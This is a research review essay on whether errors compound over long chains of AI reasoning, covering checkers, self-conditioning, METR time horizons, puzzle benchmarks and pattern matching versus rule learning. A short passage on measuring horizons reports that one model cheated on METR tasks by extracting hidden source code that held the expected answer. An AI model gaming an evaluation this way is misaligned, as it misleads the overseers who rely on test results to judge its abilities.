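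Another reply is that models can correct their own errors. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, the writer Gwern pointed out that a model can write down a wrong estimate in its chain of thought and later correct it. The chance of a correct final answer then falls and rises again, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow.

A defender of LeCun's argument replied that this answers only the claim that factual errors accumulate, not the problem of drift. A model trained on human writing has to continue its own writing, which is slightly different, and the difference grows with length. For instance, a model that mistakenly writes that a queen was captured may continue the chess game as though the queen were gone. Human chess books contain few such mistakes, so the model gets little practice in recovering from them. The post's author objected that text that a human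 would be unlikely to write can still make sense, so drift doesn't necessarily lead to errors.

LeCun's defenders also doubted that anyone could collect a large enough dataset of model mistakes with corrections. Reinforcement learning has weakened this objection, because a model that trains on its own attempts makes mistakes during training and can be rewarded for recovering from them.

Even so, the theory in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This is reasonable when every token is part of the product, as in a printed report, but not for a chain of thought, where only the final answer counts.

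### How much recovery helps

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that the language model can't recover from them. He proposes an alternative model in which a system that has gone off track has some chance of recovering at each step. He leaves it to experiment whether this model or p^N better describes systems with a checker.

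A simple case shows how much a checker could help. Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong, and a checker catches 90% of these errors before the next step begins. If the model then corrects every error that the checker catches, the error rate per step is

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

If a checker catches and corrects 90% of errors, a per-step accuracy of 0.99 effectively becomes 0.999, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. If corrected steps can also go wrong 1% of the time, but the checker examines them again, the horizon is still about 687 steps. A checker that catches only half of the errors doubles the horizon to about 138 steps.

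This calculation assumes that trying again helps. A model that fails because it lacks a skill will probably fail again, and the checker can detect the failure but not fix it. A model that checks its own work may also miss the errors it is prone to make. Miranda's example of a checker is the proof-checking program Lean, which isn't prone to the same errors as a language model.

Recovery from a wrong step can be rare without a checker or some way of looking ahead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answer questions by following links between stored facts. When the model chose each link by how good it looked at the time, it usually went wrong within the first few choices and rarely recovered. Keeping several candidate paths delayed the problem but didn't solve it. The model recovered much more often when the program around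 it explored what lay beyond each link before choosing.

When Wang and colleagues forced the first choice to be a "trap", a link that looked good but led to a poor region, all the methods failed, even looking ahead. Recovery therefore depends on the task and the surrounding program as well as on the model. These results come from one small model, and stronger models may be better at detecting their own errors.

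### Whether the error rate stays constant

In the running-total task, accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. The conversation was getting longer and filling up with the model's own mistakes, and either change might have made the model less accurate.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes by rewriting the earlier answers in the conversation. When all of those answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length had some effect. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell for both large and small models, and more wrong answers led to a larger drop.

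Language models are more likely to make mistakes when their earlier answers contain mistakes, an effect called self-conditioning. This is probably because they are trained to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of text full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because they had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards success rather than plausible continuation, or because they worked out each turn without seeing their earlier reasoning.

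*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of feedback. If q is the error rate on a clean history and c measures how strongly earlier errors raise it, the error rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). For example, with q = 1% and c = 0.05, the error rate reaches about 2.5% by step 20. The formula is only a rough illustration, since the paper doesn't estimate q or c from data.

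Self-conditioning doesn't affect p^N, the probability of a flawless chain. Because p is the chance of getting a step right when all earlier steps were right, multiplying these chances gives that probability exactly, even if errors aren't independent. Self-conditioning starts only after the first error, so if any error ruins the answer, it makes a failed attempt worse but doesn't make failure more likely. It matters when the model could otherwise recover, or when each step has some value of its own.

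Chapra and colleagues treat p^N as optimistic because an error corrupts the steps after it. This seems to be a mistake, since they also define p as the accuracy of a step that starts from a correct state. If anything, their data suggest that the formula is slightly pessimistic, because 14.5% of correct answers had an error in their written reasoning. Some attempts therefore succeeded after going wrong, perhaps often by luck.

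The constant error rate has also been central to a debate about AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many turns. METR, a research organisation, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of this human time. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, with a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

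This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work may not manage two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The model also predicts that an agent will be more reliable on shorter tasks, with an 80% horizon about a third as long as its 50% horizon, a 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and a 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's measured figure was 15 minutes.

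Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People's results didn't fit so well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant rate predicts a success rate of only 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which seems to be a slip.)

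In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data in which the failure rate fell over the course of a task for every model. The analysis replaces the constant rate with a curve that has one more adjustable number, k:

success = 0.5^((t/H)^k),

where t is the length of the task and H is the 50% horizon. If k = 1, the failure rate is constant. If k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

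The change makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon. Take an agent whose 50% horizon is one hour. With a constant rate, it would succeed on 0.4% of eight-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be 52 seconds. With k = 0.6, it would succeed on about 9% of eight-hour tasks, but its 99% horizon would be only about three seconds. Ord warns that the 99% figures are deeply uncertain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the new curve and puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher.

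A falling failure rate can come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if agents don't get more reliable as they work, as Ord had already noted in 2025. Suppose per-step accuracy stays constant at 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.999 on the other half. Average success is 55% at 20 steps. Squaring that would predict 30% at 40 steps, but the actual average is 49%, because nearly all the failures on the hard tasks happen in the first 20 steps.

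How long a task takes a person also depends on more than the number of steps. A task may take eight hours because it has many routine steps, or because a few of its steps are difficult and unusual. METR's time horizons therefore reflect both the number of steps and how far those steps are from the training data.

### Where length and distance meet

The geometric model uses one accuracy for every step. He et al. instead let accuracy vary with the situation, meaning the available skill and its input, such as inserting 3 into a tree that contains 1 and 2. They then ask what a model's accuracy on single operations can guarantee about a whole chain.

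Let ε be the model's average error on single operations, with each situation weighted by its share of the training examples. For every situation, divide the average number of times it comes up in a correct chain by its share of the training examples. The largest of these ratios is the coverage factor, C. He and colleagues prove that

probability of failure ≤ C × ε.

The proof starts from the fact that a chain can fail only if it contains a first mistake. The chance of that is at most the sum, over all situations, of the number of visits times the error rate. By the definition of C, the number of visits to each situation is at most C times its training share. Since training share times error rate sums to ε over all situations, the chance of failure is at most C × ε.

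The bound gets weaker as chains get longer. The visits in a chain of T steps add up to T, while the training shares add up to 1, so at least one of the ratios must be T or more. C is therefore at least T, provided the model has some chance of reaching every position in the chain without a mistake. It equals T only if the training examples contain the situations in the same proportions as the chains do.

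Suppose the single-skill error is 0.01 and a chain passes through 20 different situations, once each. If each situation makes up a twentieth of the training examples, C is 20 and the probability of failure is at most 20 × 0.01 = 20%. This bound is close to the 18% given by the geometric model.

Now suppose that one of the 20 situations makes up only a sixtieth of the training examples, and the other 19 share the rest equally. The chain length and the average error of 0.01 are unchanged, but C is now 60, so the bound rises to 60%.

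Failure can be that likely. If the model gets the rare situation wrong 60% of the time and makes no other mistakes, its average error is 0.6 × 1/60 = 0.01, so a test of single operations would show 99% accuracy. But every chain includes the rare situation, so 60% of chains fail. A single step far from the training data can therefore reduce accuracy more than the length of the whole chain does.

He and colleagues also give an extreme example, in which a model inserts the numbers 1 to T into a list in order. It gets every insertion right except the last, which it always gets wrong. With 20 numbers, its average error per insertion is 5%, but the final list is always wrong. So low error on single operations can't guarantee success on chains of any length.

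The bound doesn't apply to situations that never occur in the training examples. Average error doesn't measure how a model handles them, just as a good test score didn't measure how models handled the impossible prompts in Reizinger and colleagues' artificial language.

The three levels of difficulty affect C differently. Repeating one skill raises C by adding steps. Switching between skills can raise it further, because one skill has to work on another's output, and such inputs may be rare in practice on separate skills. Merging branches can make the bound fail. When two different operations are ready at once, the model has to choose between them, and training examples with a single operation never involve that choice. This agrees with He and colleagues' experiments, in which practice on separate operations did little for tasks with merging branches.

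The bound is a worst case, so a model may do much better than C × ε. It also assumes that a model is as accurate on an operation within a long task as on the same operation by itself. Sinha and colleagues' results show that this isn't always true, at least for smaller models with long histories.

A chain of steps can lead to rare situations even if every step uses the same familiar skill. If you insert three numbers in random order, the tree leans entirely to the right one time in six, as it did with 1, 2 and 3. With ten numbers, this happens about one time in 3.6 million. A model that has practised single insertions on randomly built trees will therefore have seen almost no long trees of this shape. But when it builds a tree from a sorted list, every tree along the way has this shape, so the task gets farther from the training data as the list gets longer. The model may still succeed, because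 if it has learned the comparison rule, it can apply it to a tree of any shape.

*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) gave an early sign of this mixture. It measured the error in the probabilities that two versions of GPT-2 gave to whole sentences. On longer sentences, the error was larger than the average error per token times the number of tokens, which is what it would be if errors simply added up from token to token. Longer sentences are usually rarer too, so compounding alone couldn't explain the result.

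To find out why a particular chain failed, a researcher can test the model many times on the step where it first went wrong, leaving out the earlier steps. If the model gets that step right 99% of the time, the original mistake was probably due to chance or the long history, and a retry or a shorter chain should help. If it gets the step wrong 60% of the time, the step itself is the problem, and the model will have the same trouble with any shorter chain that includes it.

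## How long a chain current models complete

Measurements of how long a chain models can complete vary widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, usually lost track of a three-by-three grid within ten changes, yet it completed about half of METR's programming tasks that take a person an hour. Some tests only make a task longer, while others also make it less familiar, so a score may reflect length alone or unfamiliarity as well.

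### Toy tasks with 5 to 50 steps

The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark, by Chapra and colleagues, mainly varies chain length. Each of its three tasks keeps the same rules while the number of steps rises from 5 to 50. In the first, a model applies rotations, shifts and swaps to a three-by-three grid. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, it adds alliances and rivalries among ten agents one at a time, and after each addition it has to work out what follows for the others. For example, two agents may now be allies because they share an ally.

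Chapra and colleagues gave each of five models 40 attempts at every length of every task, or 6,000 attempts in all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall results:

| Task | Per-step accuracy | 50% horizon | Correct at 5 steps | Correct at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.929 | 9.4 steps | 58% | 10% |
| Variables | 0.987 | 53 steps | 98% | 55% |
| Alliances | 0.863 | 4.7 steps | 35% | 5% |

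Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model also had per-step accuracies above 0.92 on the first two tasks. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 rarely got past five steps on any task. The horizons come from the geometric model, which fits the grid task only loosely, because Claude's accuracy on that task had dropped to 15% by 15 steps and then stayed between 8% and 20%.

On the alliances task, none of the other four models solved any problems of ten or more steps. Chapra and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture, but each step in this task is also much larger than in the other two. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and one new alliance can change many of them, so a horizon of 4.7 steps may involve dozens of smaller decisions. Presentation also affected the results. At 15 steps, Claude got none of 20 problems right. Telling it to restate every relationship after each update didn't help, but numbering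 the agents' positions raised its score to 20%.

Overall, 14.5% of correct answers followed a wrong intermediate step, but the share varied. For Claude, it was 8% on the variables task and 56% on the alliances task, so most of its few correct answers on the alliances task don't show that it completed the chain.

Chapra and colleagues didn't test specialised reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Their results are useful for comparing tasks, but they are weak evidence of how long a chain the models of late 2026 can complete.

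### Chains of harder problems

*R-Horizon* (2025) tests reasoning models on problems joined like Hosseini and colleagues' pairs, but in longer chains, and counts a chain as solved only if every answer is right. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from the 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, but only 24.6% of chains of five. If its chance of solving each problem were an independent 87.3%, it would solve 51% of these chains, so compounding explains more than half of the drop.

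The rest of the drop depends heavily on which problems make up the chain. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did about equally well on single problems from the 2024 and 2025 competitions:

| Problems from | Single problems | Chains of five, if accuracies multiply | Chains of five, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |

The chains were equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference. *R-Horizon* treats the 2025 problems as harder. The 2024 problems may also have been closer to the training data, because they had been on the web for longer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, raise this suspicion about problems posed one at a time, noting that people scored higher on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one.

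Most mistakes occurred within individual problems, and few came from passing an answer on incorrectly. Models also often stopped before answering all the problems. A seven-billion-parameter model solved 8.4% of chains of eight standard mathematics problems after reinforcement learning on single problems, and 50.6% after the same kind of training on chains of four, although its accuracy on single problems was about the same in both cases. A short horizon can therefore reflect a lack of practice with chains as well as a lack of ability on the steps.

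*LongCoT*, a benchmark from April 2026, also builds long problems out of manageable steps. Experts designed its 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short statement and an answer that a program can check, but solving it takes tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning, through steps that depend on one another. At release, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%, working alone. If a typical problem had 100 steps, a score of 9.8% would mean a per-step accuracy of about 97.7%, so a model could score this low and still get nearly every single step right. OpenAI and Google have both released several stronger models since, but there don't seem to be published scores for the newest ones working alone.

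### Deductions that are longer than they look

In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested eight reasoning models on logical deduction. In their benchmark, ProloNg, a model is given a list of rules and facts in the programming language Prolog and must decide whether a statement follows from them. In one small example, an employee may use a computer system if she has security training and approval, and approval depends on a background check. The model has to trace each condition back until it reaches a stated fact or finds that one is missing.

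ProloNg has 200 problems at each even depth from 0 to 22, where depth is the number of rules between the question and the most distant fact. Half of the statements follow from the rules and facts, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. All the models did well on shallow problems, but most were close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as GPT-5.5 until depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22.

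A limit of 10 or 20 steps may understate how much reasoning these models can do, because most rules have several conditions, so the problem branches and the answer depends on every branch. The median problem has 95 rules and 268 facts at depth 10, and about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts at depth 22. A model that checked every rule and fact would need hundreds of steps at depth 10 and thousands at depth 22.

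The models apparently didn't try to check every rule and fact. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, which at depth 22 is only about two tokens for each rule or fact. Most models also answered "unprovable" more often as problems got deeper. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements at depth 22, but it named the missing fact for only 34 of them. So the models probably fail at the greatest depths because they abandon the procedure, rather than because they occasionally slip while carrying it out.

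Deeper problems also take more text to state. To separate the effects of depth and length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs, each about 2,600 tokens long. On questions that needed only one fact, average accuracy was 99% with a very short program and 86% with the longer ones. On depth-10 questions about the longer programs, it fell to 68%. Reading more text and reasoning through more layers each lowered accuracy, and ProloNg's main results combine both effects.

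### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published the best-known test of this kind in June 2025, using four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if the first actor's own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

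Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could all write long reasoning before answering, but their accuracy fell to about zero once a puzzle was large enough. For Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks. Near that point the models also began writing less reasoning, though they were far from their length limit. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed a general ability to solve such problems.

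The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the results as support for his argument, made since the 1990s, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but fail outside it. He pointed out that conventional programs had solved Tower of Hanoi decades earlier.

The best-known reply was by Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It made three main objections:

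- The largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles didn't fit in the output. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. Some models also cut their lists short and wrote that the pattern continued.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure.
- When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, several of the models nearly always succeeded with 15 disks, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. This was a small trial.

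In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles that had no solution and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Their main result still held, because models had already started failing on much smaller puzzles. With eight disks, they typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves required. They failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. The researchers had deliberately excluded programs as answers, since standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data.

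Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. But in River Crossing it reliably moved 100 pairs across with a four-person boat, which took up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. So a long chain of similar moves can be easier than a short one that requires a search.

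The models failed at Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing for different reasons. In Tower of Hanoi they had learned the method but made mistakes carrying it out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this with a version of the puzzle that uses randomly labelled disks, so a memorised solution doesn't help. Accuracy fell in the same way as before, and a formula for how small errors accumulate fitted the decline. Marcus's explanation seems a better fit for River Crossing, where the models failed even when the solution was short. Shojaee and colleagues themselves suggest that larger versions of that puzzle are scarce on the web.

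One of their results fits neither explanation well. Claude made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle but failed before move 50 with 12 disks. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the entire ten-disk solution, so Claude failed at a move it had made correctly in the smaller puzzle. The prospect of a longer answer may have changed how the model approached the task, as Lawsen's examples of shortened lists also suggest.

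### Newer models and unfamiliar objects

Later models can carry out far more steps when the procedure is simple. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, could handle 2,176 steps in a single turn. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. For comparison, an 11-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 2,047 moves, though a move isn't the same as an addition.

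*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) is especially informative because it varies both length and distance. In it, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models of late 2026, had to find their way through 50 mazes, 35 of which contained a switch and a gate.

Astra solved 11 of the 15 mazes without a switch and Opus 5.5 solved seven, including some that took 77 to 89 actions. Three earlier models had solved no mazes of that size. Path length explained about 21% of the variation in progress for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, but less than 2% for Astra and Opus 5.5. Neither newer model solved any maze with a switch and a gate. They treated the unfamiliar objects as if familiar conventions applied, and eventually got stuck.

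One unfamiliar object hindered these models more than dozens of extra moves did. However, fifteen mazes is a small sample, and the results don't show what would happen on paths of 1,000 actions.

### Time horizons for programming work

METR's time horizons cover much more realistic work. They give the length of software task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs, so they reflect both chain length and distance.

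*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and put o3's at about 110 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reports that GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but only 25 minutes at 80% success. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

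METR's latest results, from November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The longest horizons are uncertain, because few tasks are hard enough to challenge the best models. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, only 31 of the 228 took a person eight hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, but for many of the long ones it has to estimate how long people take instead of measuring it.

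Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

These horizons also apply only when the model can reason in writing and use tools. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's 50% horizon without a chain of thought at about half an hour, compared with about a week in METR's tests. The two figures come from different tasks, so their ratio means little, but the gap is too large for the choice of tasks alone to explain.

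### Why a day's programming can be easier than 50 steps

In these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes on METR's tasks, about nine steps on Chapra and colleagues' grid and fewer than eight disks in Tower of Hanoi. An hour of programming surely involves more than nine decisions, so the model must have had some help with the programming that it lacked on the puzzles.

Feedback partly explains the difference between programming and the grid task. A programmer's mistakes often cause error messages or failed tests, which an agent can read before it tries again. The model gets no such feedback when it rotates the grid the wrong way, and every later state will then usually be wrong too. Software also has many acceptable solutions, while the grid has only one correct final state.

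Tools can remove most of the steps. A standard Prolog program solves even the largest ProloNg problems in about half a second, and the models that failed at Tower of Hanoi could write a short program that solved it. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with and without tools on symbolic problems with depths of 15, 127 and 255. Without tools, both models did well at depth 15 and failed at the larger depths. When they could write and run code, their accuracy at each step stayed much more stable as the depth increased. A coding agent also keeps its results in files it can reread, whereas a model that tracks alliances internally, or even in a long chain of thought, has to keep finding the latest version among the earlier ones.

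Familiarity matters as well. The web contains an enormous amount of code, and developers can use reinforcement learning on programming because a computer can check the results. METR's tests suggest that progress is slower where results are hard to check this way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But such tasks are both harder to train on and provide less feedback while the model works, so these results don't show which of the two matters more.

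The mazes come closer to separating them. Astra and Opus 5.5 received the result of every action and still failed whenever the maze contained a switch and a gate. Feedback helps a model that can already do most of the steps, because the model can correct an occasional slip, but it helps much less when the model is wrong about what one of the steps requires.

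## Matching stored patterns or learning the rule

Whether a model can identify what an unfamiliar step requires depends on what it learned from familiar ones. It may have learned a rule that covers the new case, or it may have stored many pieces of worked solutions, none of which fits. These two possibilities predict different results, so they are easier to test than the common question of whether language models "really" reason.

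### What each hypothesis predicts

Suppose a model trains on multiplication problems with numbers of up to three digits. A *rule learner* learns the times table and how to carry and add, so it succeeds wherever the rule applies. A *pattern matcher* joins together fragments of solutions it saw in training, and succeeds only when the training data contained the fragments it needs.

Both will do well on new three-digit problems, because nearly all the fragments of those problems occurred in training too. An ordinary test score therefore can't tell them apart. Other results can:

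- On four-digit numbers, the rule learner should do almost as well as before, with a few more slips because there are more steps. The pattern matcher's accuracy should drop suddenly.
- Among three-digit problems, the pattern matcher should do best on those whose fragments were common in training. The rule learner's accuracy should depend mainly on the number of steps.
- The pattern matcher may get parts of an answer right when the whole is wrong. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn it as a small pattern of its own.

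### "Faith and Fate"

The leading models of 2023 looked like pattern matchers on tests of this kind. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 three tasks. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was Einstein's puzzle, which involves using a list of clues to work out who lives in each house, which pet they keep and so on. The third was choosing numbers from a list to make the largest possible sum, without choosing any two that are next to each other in the list. For the list 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4.

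They drew each solution as a computation graph, which is like He and colleagues' dependency graphs but has a node for every value in the calculation. To multiply 7 by 49, you work out 7 × 9 = 63, write the 3 and carry the 6. Then you work out 7 × 4 = 28 and add the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. The node for 34 depends on the nodes for 28 and 6, which depend on the digits in the question.

Without special training, GPT-4 solved 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers. To test whether the models just lacked practice, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 lists and 41,000 puzzles. GPT-3 became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but did badly on larger ones. Training it to write out every step didn't fix this. In one run, they spent $50,000 training it long after it had mastered the practised sizes, but it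 got no better at larger multiplications.

Compounding errors can't explain such a sudden drop. If a model solves 99% of problems that need 9 single-digit products, and fails only because of occasional slips, it should solve about 98.7% of problems that need 12.

Dziri and colleagues also counted how often fragments of each solution occurred in the training problems, where a fragment was the whole calculation leading up to one value. Fragments from problems that GPT-3 solved were much more common in the training data than fragments from problems it got wrong. GPT-3 had also learned the shortcuts for first and last digits, and it sometimes reached a correct answer through wrong steps.

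The fragment count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rule learner could also be more accurate on operations it has practised more. The drop at larger sizes is stronger evidence, but GPT-3 may have learned a real procedure that worked only for the sizes it had seen. It never practised multiplying a four-digit number by a three-digit one, for example. These results don't describe current models. By August 2025, GPT-5 could keep a running total correct for over 2,000 steps.

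### How far substitution can go

"Pattern matching" is a vague term, and Dziri and colleagues identified it mostly after the fact. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines it precisely enough to predict which new inputs a pattern matcher can handle.

Suppose every input is three symbols long and the training data include these examples:

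- A B C gives 7
- D E C gives 7
- A B F gives 2

"A B" and "D E" gave the same answer when C followed them. A learner could treat the two fragments as interchangeable and predict that D E F also gives 2. Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and give matching answers in all of them. The *coverage* of a training set is everything you can reach from its examples by swapping equivalent fragments, and pattern matching is generalisation within that coverage.

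This definition allows much more than looking up stored answers, since D E F never occurred in training. It also explains some known failures. A model that has read "B is a parent of A" may not infer that A is a child of B, because nothing in its training data shows that the two statements are interchangeable.

Chang and colleagues tested the idea with small transformers and tasks made from random tables. One table turns the first two symbols into a hidden intermediate value, and another turns that value and the third symbol into the answer. With 50 symbols and 5,000 training examples, every new combination of familiar table entries was already within the coverage for k = 1, but the model needed about 20,000 examples to get nearly all of them right. It quickly learned combinations with many shared contexts but was still slow on those with few after 50,000 passes through the data. Greater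 variety had helped in the same way in Lake and Baroni's "jump" test.

Accuracy stayed at chance on inputs outside the coverage. This is little evidence about the model, because those inputs used a random table entry that never occurred in training, which no learner could predict better than chance.

Chang and colleagues also prove how much data a pattern matcher needs. To get every new combination in the two-table task right, it needs a number of examples that grows roughly as n^c, where n is the number of symbols and

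c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The exponent they measured was 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by about 4.8. For a task with three tables in a row, the exponent was 2.58 and the multiplier about 6. A 20-fold increase in model size didn't change the exponents, but training the model to write the intermediate values lowered the three-table exponent to 1.76. Tasks with two, three and five tables then had nearly the same exponent, because each step had become a separate one-step problem.

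Substitution works badly when one part of the input affects two steps. For example, the second symbol might help determine the intermediate value and also affect the last step directly. "A B" and "D E" may produce the same intermediate value but lead to different answers, because B and E differ. A learner can safely swap two fragments with the same intermediate value only if they also end in the same symbol. On this kind of task, models failed even when the training data contained most of the possible combinations. One model reached 96% accuracy after 36,000 passes through the data, but it represented the same intermediate value differently for each second symbol. Writing out the steps helped only partly. Many planning problems have this structure. Buying a tool, for example, changes both what you can build and how much money you have left.

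These limits apply to one way of generalising, and Chang and colleagues describe two others. A learner can use a property of an operation that holds for every input, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition. It can also reuse one operation at several steps. The researchers used random tables to rule out both, but arithmetic and ordinary language offer many opportunities to generalise in these ways.

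### Is written reasoning a mirage?

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that a model that writes out correct-looking steps is often only reproducing the kind of text it saw in training, rather than following a rule. They trained tiny transformers from scratch on puzzles with four-letter strings and two operations. One operation, "shift", moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE would become NCCYR. The other, "rotate", moves the last letter to the front, giving EAPPL. Each puzzle applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote out the result of the first operation before giving its answer.

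| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | Written step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift twice | Shift twice, new strings | 100% | 100% |
| The other three pairs of operations | Shift twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Shift and rotate in one order | The same two in the other order | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the model shifted the letters correctly but then gave the wrong answer. The right answer was the original string, since two shifts of 13 places return every letter to where it started. In the third row, the model performed the operations in the order it had practised, and its answers were right only because the order doesn't affect the result.

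Changes of length and format also caused failures. A model trained on four-letter strings got none of the three-letter or five-letter ones right, and a model trained on two operations couldn't do puzzles with one or three. Inserting meaningless symbols into the prompt lowered accuracy much more than deleting symbols did. Changes to the prompt rarely mattered unless they affected the letters or the names of the operations. Fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the new puzzles quickly fixed the failures on new pairs of operations. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning another pattern rather than a general skill.

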